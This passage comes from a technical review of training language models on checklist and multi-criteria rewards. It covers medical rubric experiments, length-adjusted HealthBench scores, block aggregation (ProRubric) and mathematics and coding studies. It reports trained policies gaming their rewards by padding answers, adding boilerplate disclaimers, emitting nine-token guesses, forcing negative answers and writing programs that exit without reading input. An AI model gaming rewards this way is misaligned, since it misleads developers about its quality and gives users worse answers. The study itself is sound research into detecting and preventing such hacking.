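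To explain it, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at what the checklists reward. They had a model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts by what the judge has to check. An answer passes a presence criterion by including something. An absence criterion requires the answer to be free of errors or of some particular content. The table's last column multiplies each group's share of the weight by the change in how often answers met its criteria.

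| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after | Points added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | 6.2 |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | 3.2 |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | 0.8 |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | 2.9 |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | 0.6 |
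| No factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | 0.1 |
| Absence of particular content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −0.3 |

The presence criteria in the first five rows hold 90.2% of the weight. The share met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, which added more than 13 points to the policy's score. The absence criteria in the last two rows hold 8.6%, and the share met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%, which lowered the score by less than 0.2 points. This drop came entirely from criteria that rule out particular content, such as made-up eligibility rules. Answers passed the criteria on factual errors slightly more often than before. The model could not classify the remaining 1.1% of the weight.

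Scores improved most on disclaimers, which carry 8.4% of the weight but supplied more than a fifth of the total gain. One sentence advising the reader to consult a healthcare provider fits almost any medical answer, while a specific statement requires a different fact each time. This matches the prediction that, for equal effort, training gains most on the criteria that are easiest to pass.

Checklists contain many presence criteria because it is easier to list what a good answer contains than to list possible faults. An answer can be misleading, bloated, off the point, overconfident or subtly false, and many of these faults appear only after the policy has started to write differently. A general criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" covers many errors, but because it is pass/fail, an answer loses as much for one mistake as for ten. The untrained model already failed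 the criteria on factual errors almost two-thirds of the time. Once an answer has failed such a criterion, another false claim loses nothing more on it, and every additional claim still has some chance of meeting a presence criterion.

The average length of the trained model's answers rose from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The researchers broke answers down into factual claims and checked them at eight points in training. They compared answers only to the same prompt across checkpoints, because difficult prompts have both fewer passes and more errors, which would hide the relationship between passes and errors within a prompt. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the proportion of incorrect claims hardly changed (−0.01). This suggests that the extra errors came mostly from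 the model making more claims, rather than from its claims becoming less accurate. The number of absence criteria met was unrelated to length.

All of this is correlation, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, came closer to testing the explanation by changing the reward. They used the same 7-billion model and the same medical checklists, with a different training judge. They treat the weighted share of criteria met as recall, and add a measure of precision: the share of an answer's sentences that are both factually correct and necessary for meeting the criteria. The new reward is a weighted harmonic mean of the two,

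r = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

where a β above 1 gives more importance to recall. With β = 1, an answer with a recall of 0.60 and a precision of 0.20 earns 0.30. If cutting the padding raises precision to 0.50 and lowers recall to 0.55, the reward goes up to 0.52.

After training on the plain checklist reward, the model won only 10.6% of comparisons against its untrained version, as judged by GPT-5.4 without a checklist. After training on the new reward, it won 68.0%, and its answers were less than half as long while meeting a similar share of the criteria. On HealthBench, the win rate rose from 22.1% to 74.1%. The improvement is unsurprising because the new reward directly rewards accuracy and concision, which are also criteria for the comparison judge. The new reward also replaces the sum with a formula in which high recall cannot fully make up for low precision.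 The experiment therefore supports the idea that the plain reward was missing something, but it does not show whether the checklist was incomplete or its items were badly combined, which is the explanation that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* prefers.

Checklist training doesn't always lengthen answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), another study of training models on medical questions, the original model's final answers averaged 683 tokens. The average fell to 425 after training on human-written checklists, and to 364 after training on the study's own, more reusable criteria. *Health-SCORE* notes that shorter answers can still contain other kinds of shortcuts.

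### Correcting scores for length

OpenAI has dealt with part of the problem on the testing side. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) points out that longer answers have more opportunities to meet positive criteria, so a developer could raise a HealthBench score by making answers longer without making them more useful. It therefore reports scores on HealthBench and on HealthBench Professional after an adjustment for length. To estimate the size of the adjustment, OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* writes the formula out. If s is the original score of an answer between 0 and 1, and ℓ is its length in characters, then

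adjusted score = s − c(ℓ − 2,000)

Answers longer than 2,000 characters lose points, and shorter ones gain points. On a scale of 0 to 100, the penalty for every 500 characters is 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional, 2.99 on the original HealthBench and 3.92 on its Hard subset.

Adjusting for length can change which model scores higher. On the original HealthBench, GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 and GPT-5 scored 63.1, but GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,222 characters and GPT-5's averaged 2,904. After the adjustment, GPT-5.1 scored 50.9 and GPT-5 scored 57.7. More recent gains do not come from longer answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's adjusted score on HealthBench Professional is 64.7, compared with 51.8 for GPT-5.5, and its answers are about 600 characters shorter.

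The adjustment can also be used to estimate roughly how much the Scale AI policy gained by writing longer answers. During medical training, its HealthBench score rose from 21.2 to 30.8, and its average answer grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. At 2.99 points per 500 characters, the extra length would account for 8.2 of the 9.6 points. OpenAI estimated that rate using its own models, which are much stronger, so the true figure for a 7-billion-parameter model could be quite different.

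A length penalty can't distinguish padding from a paragraph that the reader needs. It also rewards brevity in itself. On the Hard subset, the formula would add 15.7 points to the score of an empty answer. This matters little when the models being tested attempt the question, but a policy trained on the adjusted score could learn to earn those points.

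## The same medical criteria added up in different ways

The Scale AI experiments left two explanations open. The medical checklists may lack criteria for the faults that training produced, as Mahmoud and colleagues suspect, or adding up the verdicts may be the mistake. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published in September 2026, tests the second explanation by keeping the criteria's wording and changing the rule that combines the verdicts.

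The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical prompts from RubricHub, which also supplied the Scale AI checklists. Each checklist has around 30 criteria. They used GRPO for 300 steps, with eight answers per prompt. Doubao-mini judged the answers during training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the trained models. The researchers ran nearly every version of the training three times with different random seeds, so chance is less of a concern than with Scale AI's single runs.

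### Coverage and appropriateness

The study gives each medical policy two scores out of 100, both from HealthBench. Coverage is the usual HealthBench score, which uses criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which physicians wrote to apply across many conversations. They measure whether an answer makes the right decision for the user, for example whether it clearly states an emergency referral. Training used neither set, but the coverage criteria resemble the training checklists, since both list specific points for one conversation.

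With the additive reward, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In the 8-billion-parameter version, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the training and tested the model every 50 steps, more than half of the drop in appropriateness had occurred by step 50.

One HealthBench user writes only "My baby has a fever." Two consensus criteria apply. The first requires a referral that is suitably urgent but not alarmist, and not so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care. The second requires the answer either to ask for the information that would determine whether this is an emergency or to give advice for each likely situation. The trained policy wrote 10,890 characters and failed both. Its answers averaged about 11,700 characters, up from 3,000 before training.

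A model still judges appropriateness, using the physicians' criteria. On a balanced measure of agreement with about 61,000 physician labels, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62, and the average physician scored 0.65. Appropriateness also fell with other models as judges, but by different amounts. It fell 19 points with GPT-5.6-luna, from 33.7 to 14.4, but only 8 with Doubao-lite, from 78.0 to 69.8. Doubao-lite belongs to the same model family as the training judge. Before training, Doubao-lite passed and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed the same answer on 27.5% of the physician criteria. After training, this rose to about 45%. Much of that disagreement may concern advice that is in the answer but hard to find.

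### What an edit earns before any training

The researchers also measured the incentives in the additive reward directly. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited each answer in several ways, and recorded how much each edit changed the reward, on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming a concrete item from the checklist without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average. Recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about 1 point, so the last two effects are no larger than the noise.

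If a checklist has 30 equally weighted criteria, each is worth just over 3 points. Naming one item therefore raised the score by as much as meeting two criteria, while deleting the key advice lowered it by less than a third of one criterion's value. If the two effects simply add, an answer that lost its key advice and gained one empty mention would score about 6 points higher.

### Criteria that must hold together

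The study's main alternative to the sum divides each checklist into two to five blocks that follow the stages of a consultation. In triage, these are ruling out emergencies, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go. An answer gets credit for a block only if it meets every criterion in it. Let qᵢ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion i and 0 if it doesn't. The verdict on a block k with n criteria is the product

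sₖ = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

so one failure makes the whole block worth nothing. The block's weight Wₖ is the total weight of its criteria, and the reward for K blocks is

r = (W₁s₁ + W₂s₂ + … + W_K s_K) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_K)

The derivative of the expected reward gives the value of improving one criterion. If answers meet the criteria independently, each with probability pᵢ, then for a criterion i in block k

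∂E[r]/∂pᵢ = Wₖ / (W₁ + … + W_K) × (the product of pⱼ over the other criteria in block k)

Under the plain sum, this derivative is just the criterion's own share of the weight, whatever else the answer contains.

In the chest-pain checklist, suppose a block contains the ambulance criterion, which 2% of answers meet, and two criteria about explaining the pain, each of which 90% of answers meet. The block holds 3/20 of the weight. Under the sum, all three criteria have a derivative of 0.05. In the block, the derivative is 0.15 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.12 for the ambulance criterion and 0.15 × 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.0027 for each of the other two. Better explanations therefore add very little to the expected reward until more answers mention the ambulance. Sampling is still a problem because only 1.6% of answers complete the block. In about 88% of groups of eight sampled answers, none does, and the block then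 has no effect on the advantages.

In the researchers' full method, ProRubric, a language model also rewrites each block as a short description ending with a failure clause, which names conditions under which the block fails regardless of what else the answer contains. This lets a block penalise faults that no criterion mentioned, such as burying an urgent referral or ordering a needless test.

One training prompt comes from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The model turned the prompt's 32 criteria into four blocks. The emergency block fails if the answer omits urgent medical evaluation, presents the situation as non-urgent, or leaves out the advice not to eat or drink. That block holds 59 of the 233 units of weight, and the block on possible causes holds 118. Unlike a veto over the whole reward, a failure clause cancels only its own block, so an answer that presents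 this accident as non-urgent can still earn 75% of the total.

The researchers repeated the edit test with the other rules. The last column of the table is implicit aggregation.

| Edit to the answer | Sum | Same wording, in blocks | ProRubric | One overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| Add a needless test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
| Drop the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
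| Reword only | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Grouping removed the reward for naming an item but did not increase the penalty for dropping the key advice. This is surprising if the problem with a sum is that passes on other criteria make up for that omission. The formula offers a possible explanation, since an answer that already fails a block has no credit there to lose, and the untrained model's answers probably fail most blocks. Grouping may therefore help mainly by removing the reward for padding, and discourage the model from dropping the key advice only later, once it can complete whole blocks.

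### The trained policies

The table shows the scores DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three seeds. The KL penalty in the last four rows penalizes the policy for moving its answer probabilities away from those of the starting model, and the number is the penalty's strength.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
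| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same wording, in blocks | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same wording, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric, graded credit for each block | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric, everything in one block | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
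| Sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, KL penalty 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Sum, KL penalty 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty 0.04 | 53.6 | 28.4 | 3,300 |

Grouping the same criteria into blocks recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 appropriateness points lost with the sum, and using one overall score recovered 10.7. Coverage also improved. These two versions are the clearest evidence that the aggregation rule matters because they keep the criteria the same, while ProRubric also rewrites them and adds failure clauses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote the ProRubric blocks and judged the results, but blocks from a different model led to a similar score (38.1 against 39.8 with the same seed).

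The results were similar for the 8-billion-parameter model. Its appropriateness score was 29.5 with the sum, about 41 with verbatim blocks, 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 with one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues had already found that the overall score worked better than the sum, and the later *KMed-31B Technical Report* reports the same result once its scores take length into account. Answers under the overall score were half as long as under the sum in the KMed runs but only about 9% shorter here, so brevity cannot be the overall score's only advantage.

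The strict all-or-nothing rule seems unimportant. Graded credit, from 0 to 3 for each block, worked about as well as pass or fail, and so did a single block for the whole checklist. In all of these versions, the judge reads a block and returns one verdict on it, so no program multiplies separate verdicts. In the single-block version, the judge is very unlikely to have applied all thirty conditions strictly. An answer with an independent 80% chance of meeting each condition would meet all thirty about once in 800 attempts, which would have left the policy almost nothing to learn from. The judge was probably forming an overall impression of the block instead. Even so, about two thirds of the sampled groups had identical rewards, which may explain the lower coverage. The researchers claim that it helps to avoid scoring each criterion separately and adding up the results, but they don't claim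 that joint grouping is the better rule.

The remaining rows are tests of other explanations for the collapse. Halving the limit on answer length made answers 42% shorter and left appropriateness almost unchanged. But those answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, and every policy in the table that scores above 40 writes fewer than 5,000 characters. The experiment shows that moderate trimming doesn't help, but it doesn't show that length is harmless. In a separate comparison, both policies answered under the same 2,048-token limit, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric to the sum in 83% of the medical pairs it could decide. ProRubric's answers may still have been shorter, because sharing a limit didn't make the two policies' answers equally long.

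The weighted version tripled the weight of critical criteria, which made up 13.5% of the list. It gave no weight to duplicates and formatting, and it subtracted points for needless tests. Appropriateness did not improve. But if the original weights were equal, the critical criteria carried only about 38% of the new total weight, so an answer could miss all of them and still earn most of the reward. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this reweighting than against weighting in general.

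When the criteria were summed, a KL penalty of 0.01 reduced coverage without restoring much appropriateness. A penalty of 0.04 brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but mostly because the policy had stopped learning. It kept only a third of the coverage gain, and its answers were nearly as short as before training. ProRubric did better at 0.01, keeping almost half of its coverage gain and scoring 48.0 on appropriateness. Before the test, the researchers predicted that ProRubric would lead the sum by at least 10 points at a penalty of 0.005 and by at least 5 at 0.04. It led by 11.1 and 4.3, so the second prediction failed.

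### Missing criteria or a bad sum

The table supports the claim that the aggregation rule is one cause of the collapse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes a stronger claim in places, that only changes to the aggregation affect appropriateness. One of its own experiments contradicts this. The researchers added a single fixed criterion to every checklist, which required the answer to address what the user asked, stay within scope and suit the person asking. They scored it separately and added it to the sum like any other criterion. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, close to the 34.9 reached with verbatim blocks, and coverage also rose slightly.

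This is close to the test that Mahmoud and colleagues had proposed for their own account, in which the checklists leave out important faults. The researchers object that the new criterion checks almost exactly what the physicians' criteria check, so the policy was training on something close to the evaluation. That is a fair reason not to count it as part of their method, but a weaker reason to discount it as evidence about the cause, because the missing-criteria account is that checklists omit things physicians consider essential.

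The new criterion also had a large weight, equal to the average weight of a ProRubric block. In a checklist with four blocks, it carried a fifth of the reward, several times as much as a typical criterion. The training judge applied it erratically. It failed 54% of the untrained model's answers on this criterion, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of those failures and rated about half of them unjustified. The criterion responded mostly to added material, since inserting terms from the checklist raised the failure rate to 81.7%, while deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57.1%.

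The two remedies work well together. With the added criterion, ProRubric reached 43.1 and the overall score reached 44.1. The combination would have reached 44.9 if the two gains had simply added up, so they overlap little. This is consistent with the checklists omitting something important and the sum also rewarding padding. How much each remedy contributes depends on the judge. With GPT-5.6-luna as the judge, verbatim blocks gained 8 points over the sum and the added criterion gained fewer than 4.

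Ryu and colleagues gained less from extra criteria. In their results table, a policy trained on the plain medical checklist beat its untrained version in 3.1% of comparisons on RubricHub prompts and 7.1% on HealthBench. (The 10.6% and 22.1% in their abstract are for a variant that adds new criteria during training.) They then added two general criteria to every checklist, requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. The win rates rose only to 4.3% and 18.5%, compared with 68.0% and 74.1% with the harmonic mean of precision and coverage.

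The two general criteria were probably too strict to have much effect on training, so this result supports the aggregation account less than it first appears to. A long answer from a 7-billion-parameter model will nearly always contain at least one unnecessary sentence or false claim, so these criteria would rarely distinguish between sampled answers. The fixed criterion in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* could do so because it failed only about half of the untrained model's answers.

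Another experiment by Ryu and colleagues separates the effect of how precision is measured from the effect of how the scores are combined. They kept the sentence-by-sentence measure of precision but replaced the harmonic mean with a simple average of precision and coverage, which works like a sum. Precision reached 55.3%, slightly above the 53.2% with the harmonic mean and more than double the 25.5% with the plain checklist. So a sum can discourage padding if one of its terms measures padding well. But coverage was 26.2%, down from 32.5% with the harmonic mean, because high precision now made up for low coverage.

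*From Structure to Validity* (2026) also held its criteria fixed while varying how they were weighted and combined, and found no consistent improvement. It used the criteria to evaluate answers, not to train a model. The two results are compatible, since rules that give similar results for most existing answers can still give different results for the unusual answers a model learns to produce in training.

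No version of the reward explains the whole loss. Even the overall score with the added criterion recovers only 18 of the 28 points, and the only policies that return to the untrained level barely changed during training. The two judges that compared answers without any criteria disagreed about whether ProRubric was an improvement. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it to the untrained model in about two thirds of the medical pairs it could decide, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to the blocks, whose weights still add up, so a policy can gain by writing more.

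They also describe the gap as a trade-off, since the untrained model scores well on appropriateness by giving cautious answers that meet few specific requirements. Supervised training on RubricHub's published answers casts doubt on this trade-off, because a model of this size can evidently do well on both measures. Each published answer had the highest checklist score of six candidates, and the model learned to imitate these answers without any reward. Its appropriateness score reached 66.3, compared with 54.1 for the untrained model, and it scored about the same as ProRubric on HealthBench's ordinary criteria (35.1 against 34.7).

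The researchers conclude that the data do harm only when they become an additive reward. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because supervised training supplies complete answers to copy, while a reward can only reinforce answers the policy already writes. The training set also included prompts from science, dialogue and writing. The comparison does show that choosing answers by their checklist score is not harmful in itself, though picking the best of six applies far less pressure than 300 rounds of reinforcement. Imitation also lowered the model's score on the multiple-choice science test GPQA-Diamond from 41.1 to 36.0, while training with the sum raised it to 44.7.

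### Science, dialogue and writing

To compare medicine with other subjects, the researchers needed a measure that did not depend on physicians. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored answers to 200 prompts in each domain on four general criteria: whether the answer addresses the main request first, adapts to the user's situation, includes only useful material without repetition, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The last two columns of the table show the edit test results under the additive reward in each domain.

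| Domain | Untrained score | Change with the sum | Change with ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

The results for dialogue resemble those for medicine, but the loss was smaller. Blocks of verbatim criteria and a single overall score each recovered most of it. In science, each of these methods recovered at most 3.2 points, and rewriting the criteria one by one recovered about 2, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. So in science, the wording of the blocks matters as well as the grouping.

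One reason may be that science criteria require work that a policy can't fake by mentioning a term, such as deriving a threshold energy from a conserved quantity. Naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 science answers, compared with 37 of 300 in medicine. The researchers suspect that a judge has trouble checking several such derivations at once when they appear word for word in a block. But the science checklists also average 7.5 criteria instead of around 30, and some have negative weights, so there is less to group. Four domains are too few to separate the effect of the subject from that of the checklist.

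The science policies improved in some respects. Training with the sum raised their coverage on ResearchQA, a test based on survey articles, from 51.8 to 62.9, and their answers beat the untrained model's in 262 of 300 pairs judged by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Their loss on the four general criteria came mostly from superfluous material and poorer adaptation to the user, so someone who wants a thorough survey might reasonably prefer the trained model. ProRubric scored slightly lower than the sum on ResearchQA, at 61.1, because it tended to leave out minor cases.

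Writing is the exception that the edit test did not predict. Adding unrequested material raised the reward nearly as much there as in medicine, and it made answers much more likely to fail the criterion against superfluous content. Yet training with the sum raised the writing score by 16 points. The researchers suggest that writing policies may work extra material into a piece instead of adding it at the end, but the reward differed little when they placed the same amount of material in either position. The untrained model scored lowest in writing, so it had more room to improve there. A writing checklist may also describe the finished piece more closely, so that meeting more criteria makes the piece better, whereas a worried parent may need only one of thirty medical points.

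## Correctness and an easier goal rewarded equally in mathematics and coding

In medicine, any estimate of what a policy has lost depends on some judge's view of a good answer. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, avoided this problem by using two pass/fail criteria that a program can check. The first, which they call the primary reward, is always a correct answer to a mathematics or programming problem. The second, the auxiliary reward, is something much easier, such as keeping the answer under 200 tokens. Brevity is a reasonable goal and a program can measure it exactly, so if training goes wrong, the cause must be how the reward combines the two criteria or how GRPO uses that reward.

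### A model with three kinds of answer

The theory describes a policy that answers a single prompt with one of three actions. The null action earns nothing. The easy action always earns the auxiliary reward, and also earns the primary reward with probability η. The hard action, a serious attempt at the problem, earns both rewards with probability η. If it doesn't earn both, it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ and otherwise earns nothing. η measures how compatible the two goals are, and ρ, the primary success rate, measures how often a serious attempt works.

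With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, and brevity as the auxiliary reward, the two actions compare as follows.

| Outcome | Easy action | Hard action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and brief | 10% | 10% |
| Correct only | 0% | 81% |
| Brief only | 90% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 9% |
| Average sum of the two rewards | 1.10 | 1.01 |

The hard action is correct 91% of the time but earns less on average than the easy action, because 9% of its attempts fail, while the easy action always earns some reward. In general, the difference is (1 − η)(1 − ρ) times the value of one pass.

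The first theorem covers symmetric rules, meaning those where swapping the two verdicts doesn't change the reward. The rule must also reward one pass more than none, and two passes at least as much as one. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO drives the probability of the easy action to 1. This holds for any group size of at least two, any step size and any starting policy that gives each action a nonzero probability, including one that almost always takes the hard action.

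The proof compares the two actions using the same random draw, which decides whether an answer earns both rewards. If it does, the actions earn the same. Otherwise, the easy action always earns one reward, while the hard action earns one of equal value only with probability ρ. The easy action therefore never earns less and sometimes earns more. Raising one answer's reward while the rest of its group stays fixed never lowers its GRPO advantage, so the easy action has the higher average advantage whatever the current policy is. Because advantages in a group sum to zero, the easy action's average advantage must be positive and the hard action's negative once the null action has almost disappeared.

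Until then, the hard action can become more common. Li and colleagues calculated one case with the values in the table, groups of eight, and a policy that starts with 50% null, 5% easy and 45% hard answers. At first, the hard action's share grows as the null action's shrinks. The easy action then overtakes the hard one and reaches 99% after 10,235 updates. If the developer values 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity, the average true value rises and then falls towards 0.19. A policy that always took the hard action would score 0.83.

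The theorem replaces random sampling with the average update, omits the clipping and KL penalty that GRPO often includes, and describes only the limit, which can take a million updates to approach. It also assumes that the two goals compete. In the chest-pain example, an answer could have headings and mention the ambulance, so a policy that had mastered headings could still learn to mention the ambulance. In the theorem, no action aims at both goals, so a policy achieves both only by chance. Whether the outcome counts as reward hacking depends on what the developer wants. It would not count for a developer who valued brevity exactly as much as correctness.

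### Nine-token answers

For the mathematics experiments, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B for 500 steps on hard problems from the Big-Math collection, with answers limited to 512 tokens. In the brevity setting, the auxiliary reward goes to answers shorter than 200 tokens, and some correct solutions are that short. In the negative-answer setting, it goes to any answer with a negative final number. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative solution, so this reward simulates a faulty grader.

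The table gives pass@4, the share of 1,498 held-out problems on which at least one of four sampled answers is correct. The last row shows results for the researchers' remedy, which gives the auxiliary reward only when the answer is correct.

| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Tokens per answer, brevity, 4B | Negative, 1.7B | Negative, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.140 | 0.076 | 497 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
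| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 310 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Sum, equal weights | 0.138 | 0.220 | 9 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Sum, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.142 | 0.219 | 9 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Constraint on the auxiliary rate | 0.140 | 0.222 | 9 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| Distance from the best trade-offs | 0.151 | 0.203 | 9 | 0.032 | 0.040 |
| Sum, no division by standard deviation | 0.174 | 0.212 | 9 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
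| Each reward normalised separately | 0.151 | 0.217 | 9 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| Auxiliary paid only if correct | 0.453 | 0.581 | 175 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

When correctness and brevity were rewarded equally, Qwen3-4B stopped reasoning and wrote a nine-token template containing a guess. Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, the smaller model gave only a boxed 1, but the correct answer is 4. When the easier goal was to give a negative answer, both models gave a negative number at least 99.9% of the time.

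Qwen3-4B's guesses still scored higher than the untrained model's answers, 0.220 against 0.076. The untrained model's answers averaged 497 tokens, so the 512-token limit probably cut most of them off before they reached a result. In this case, training with the sum kept the model from improving as much as it could have, but didn't take away an ability it had already shown.

The Llama models lost ability more clearly. On a set of problems chosen to suit them, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B answered 50% and 55% correctly before training. After training with the equal sum in the negative-answer setting, they answered 6.5% and 6.1% correctly, whereas training on correctness alone raised both to 77%. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model, scored about as well as the same model trained on correctness alone for most of the run, but then dropped to 4.4%, compared with 70.8% for the correctness-only version.

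Rewarding brevity reduced accuracy less in the stronger models. The 30-billion-parameter model ended at 57.9% correct, after repeatedly falling into the short template and recovering. Llama-3.1-8B learned to reason within its limit of 128 tokens and kept its accuracy between 55% and 62%. When the two rewards are simply added, short reasoning earns more than guessing, so training doesn't push a policy that finds it away from it. The three-action model omits short reasoning, so its prediction fits the negative-answer setting better than the brevity setting.

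### Constraints, minimums and separate normalisation

Taking the smaller of the two rewards means rewarding only answers that are both correct and brief. For two criteria, this is the same all-or-nothing rule as a ProRubric block, and the theorem doesn't cover it because a brief wrong answer earns nothing. But training with this rule still failed. In the brevity setting, Qwen3-4B ended with the same nine-token guesses, 20.5% of which were correct. With the researchers' remedy, the same model gave answers that were both correct and brief 33.2% of the time, so the minimum rule would have scored that policy higher. The model apparently found lucky guesses first, and long correct solutions earned no reward that could have kept it reasoning. In the negative-answer setting, the rule can reward only the 5% of problems with negative solutions. Qwen3-1.7B stalled at 0.387, and Qwen3-4B collapsed.

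The constrained version adds the auxiliary reward with a multiplier that rises while fewer than half of the answers earn that reward and falls when more do. Once more than half earned it, the multiplier dropped to zero within about twenty steps, leaving correctness as the only reward. The policy still did not recover, because every answer was by then a bare guess and GRPO had no worked solutions to reinforce.

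A KL penalty of 0.01 did not prevent the collapse, and a penalty of 1 mostly prevented learning. Li and colleagues also adapted *Rubric Dropout* by ignoring the auxiliary reward in a random half of the groups. This worked in one of four cases, Qwen3-4B in the negative-answer setting, where 48.8% of single answers were correct, compared with 50.3% after training on correctness alone.

Separate normalisation comes from Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, who designed it to prevent reward hacking. Because GRPO normalises only the total, a reward that varies a lot between answers has more influence than one that varies little. MO-GRPO normalises each reward within the group before adding:

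A = (r_P − mean of r_P) / (standard deviation of r_P) + (r_A − mean of r_A) / (standard deviation of r_A)

In a translation task that rewarded accuracy and readability in Japanese, a Llama model trained with ordinary GRPO eventually stopped writing Japanese, because the readability measure gave high scores to text without difficult Japanese words. One reward had far more influence than the other. MO-GRPO, which gives both the same influence, kept the model translating. Equal influence does not help when one reward is much easier to earn, and MO-GRPO collapsed in both of Li and colleagues' mathematics settings. Their theorem does not cover MO-GRPO, because a correct long answer and a brief wrong one can receive different advantages in the same group. In their numerical model with ρ = 0.9, MO-GRPO can keep choosing the hard action once η exceeds about 0.18, but only from some starting points.

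Li and colleagues do not report repeated runs of each version with different random seeds. But they tested one rule that looks different from the sum and gives identical advantages when both rewards are pass/fail. Its final accuracy was within a percentage point of the sum's in all four mathematics cases, a far smaller difference than those between collapsed and healthy runs.

### Programs that finish early

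In the programming experiments, a program earns the primary reward if it passes all the tests for a problem. In the speed setting, it earns the auxiliary reward if it uses less than 60 milliseconds of processor time, as some correct programs do. The instant-exit setting lowers the limit to 3 milliseconds, and no correct program is that fast. The models trained on 3,741 problems, and the table gives pass@4 on 185 others.

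| Training reward | Speed, 1.7B | Speed, 4B | Instant exit, 1.7B | Instant exit, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.176 | 0.459 | 0.176 | 0.459 |
| Correctness only | 0.325 | 0.593 | 0.325 | 0.593 |
| Sum, equal weights | 0.096 | 0.350 | 0.000 | 0.108 |
| Sum, no division by standard deviation | 0.132 | 0.391 | 0.008 | 0.075 |
| Each reward normalised separately | 0.148 | 0.372 | 0.016 | 0.123 |
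| Auxiliary paid only if correct | 0.355 | 0.595 | 0.335 | 0.585 |

With every symmetric rule, both models ended below their untrained versions. In the examples Li and colleagues print, the policies trained on the sum write programs that output a constant without reading the input. The smaller model was already close to this behaviour before any training, when 64% of its programs exited within 3 milliseconds.

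### Why a small weight can have a large effect

Giving the auxiliary reward less weight does not always keep GRPO from sacrificing correctness, even when a more correct policy would earn more reward. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for a negative answer, Qwen3-1.7B learned a policy that was correct 2.7% of the time and negative 99.9% of the time, for an average reward of 0.12. The policy from correctness-only training would have earned 0.28 under the same weights. Likewise, in the brevity setting, Qwen3-4B learned a policy that earned 0.28, while the correctness-only policy would have earned 0.47.

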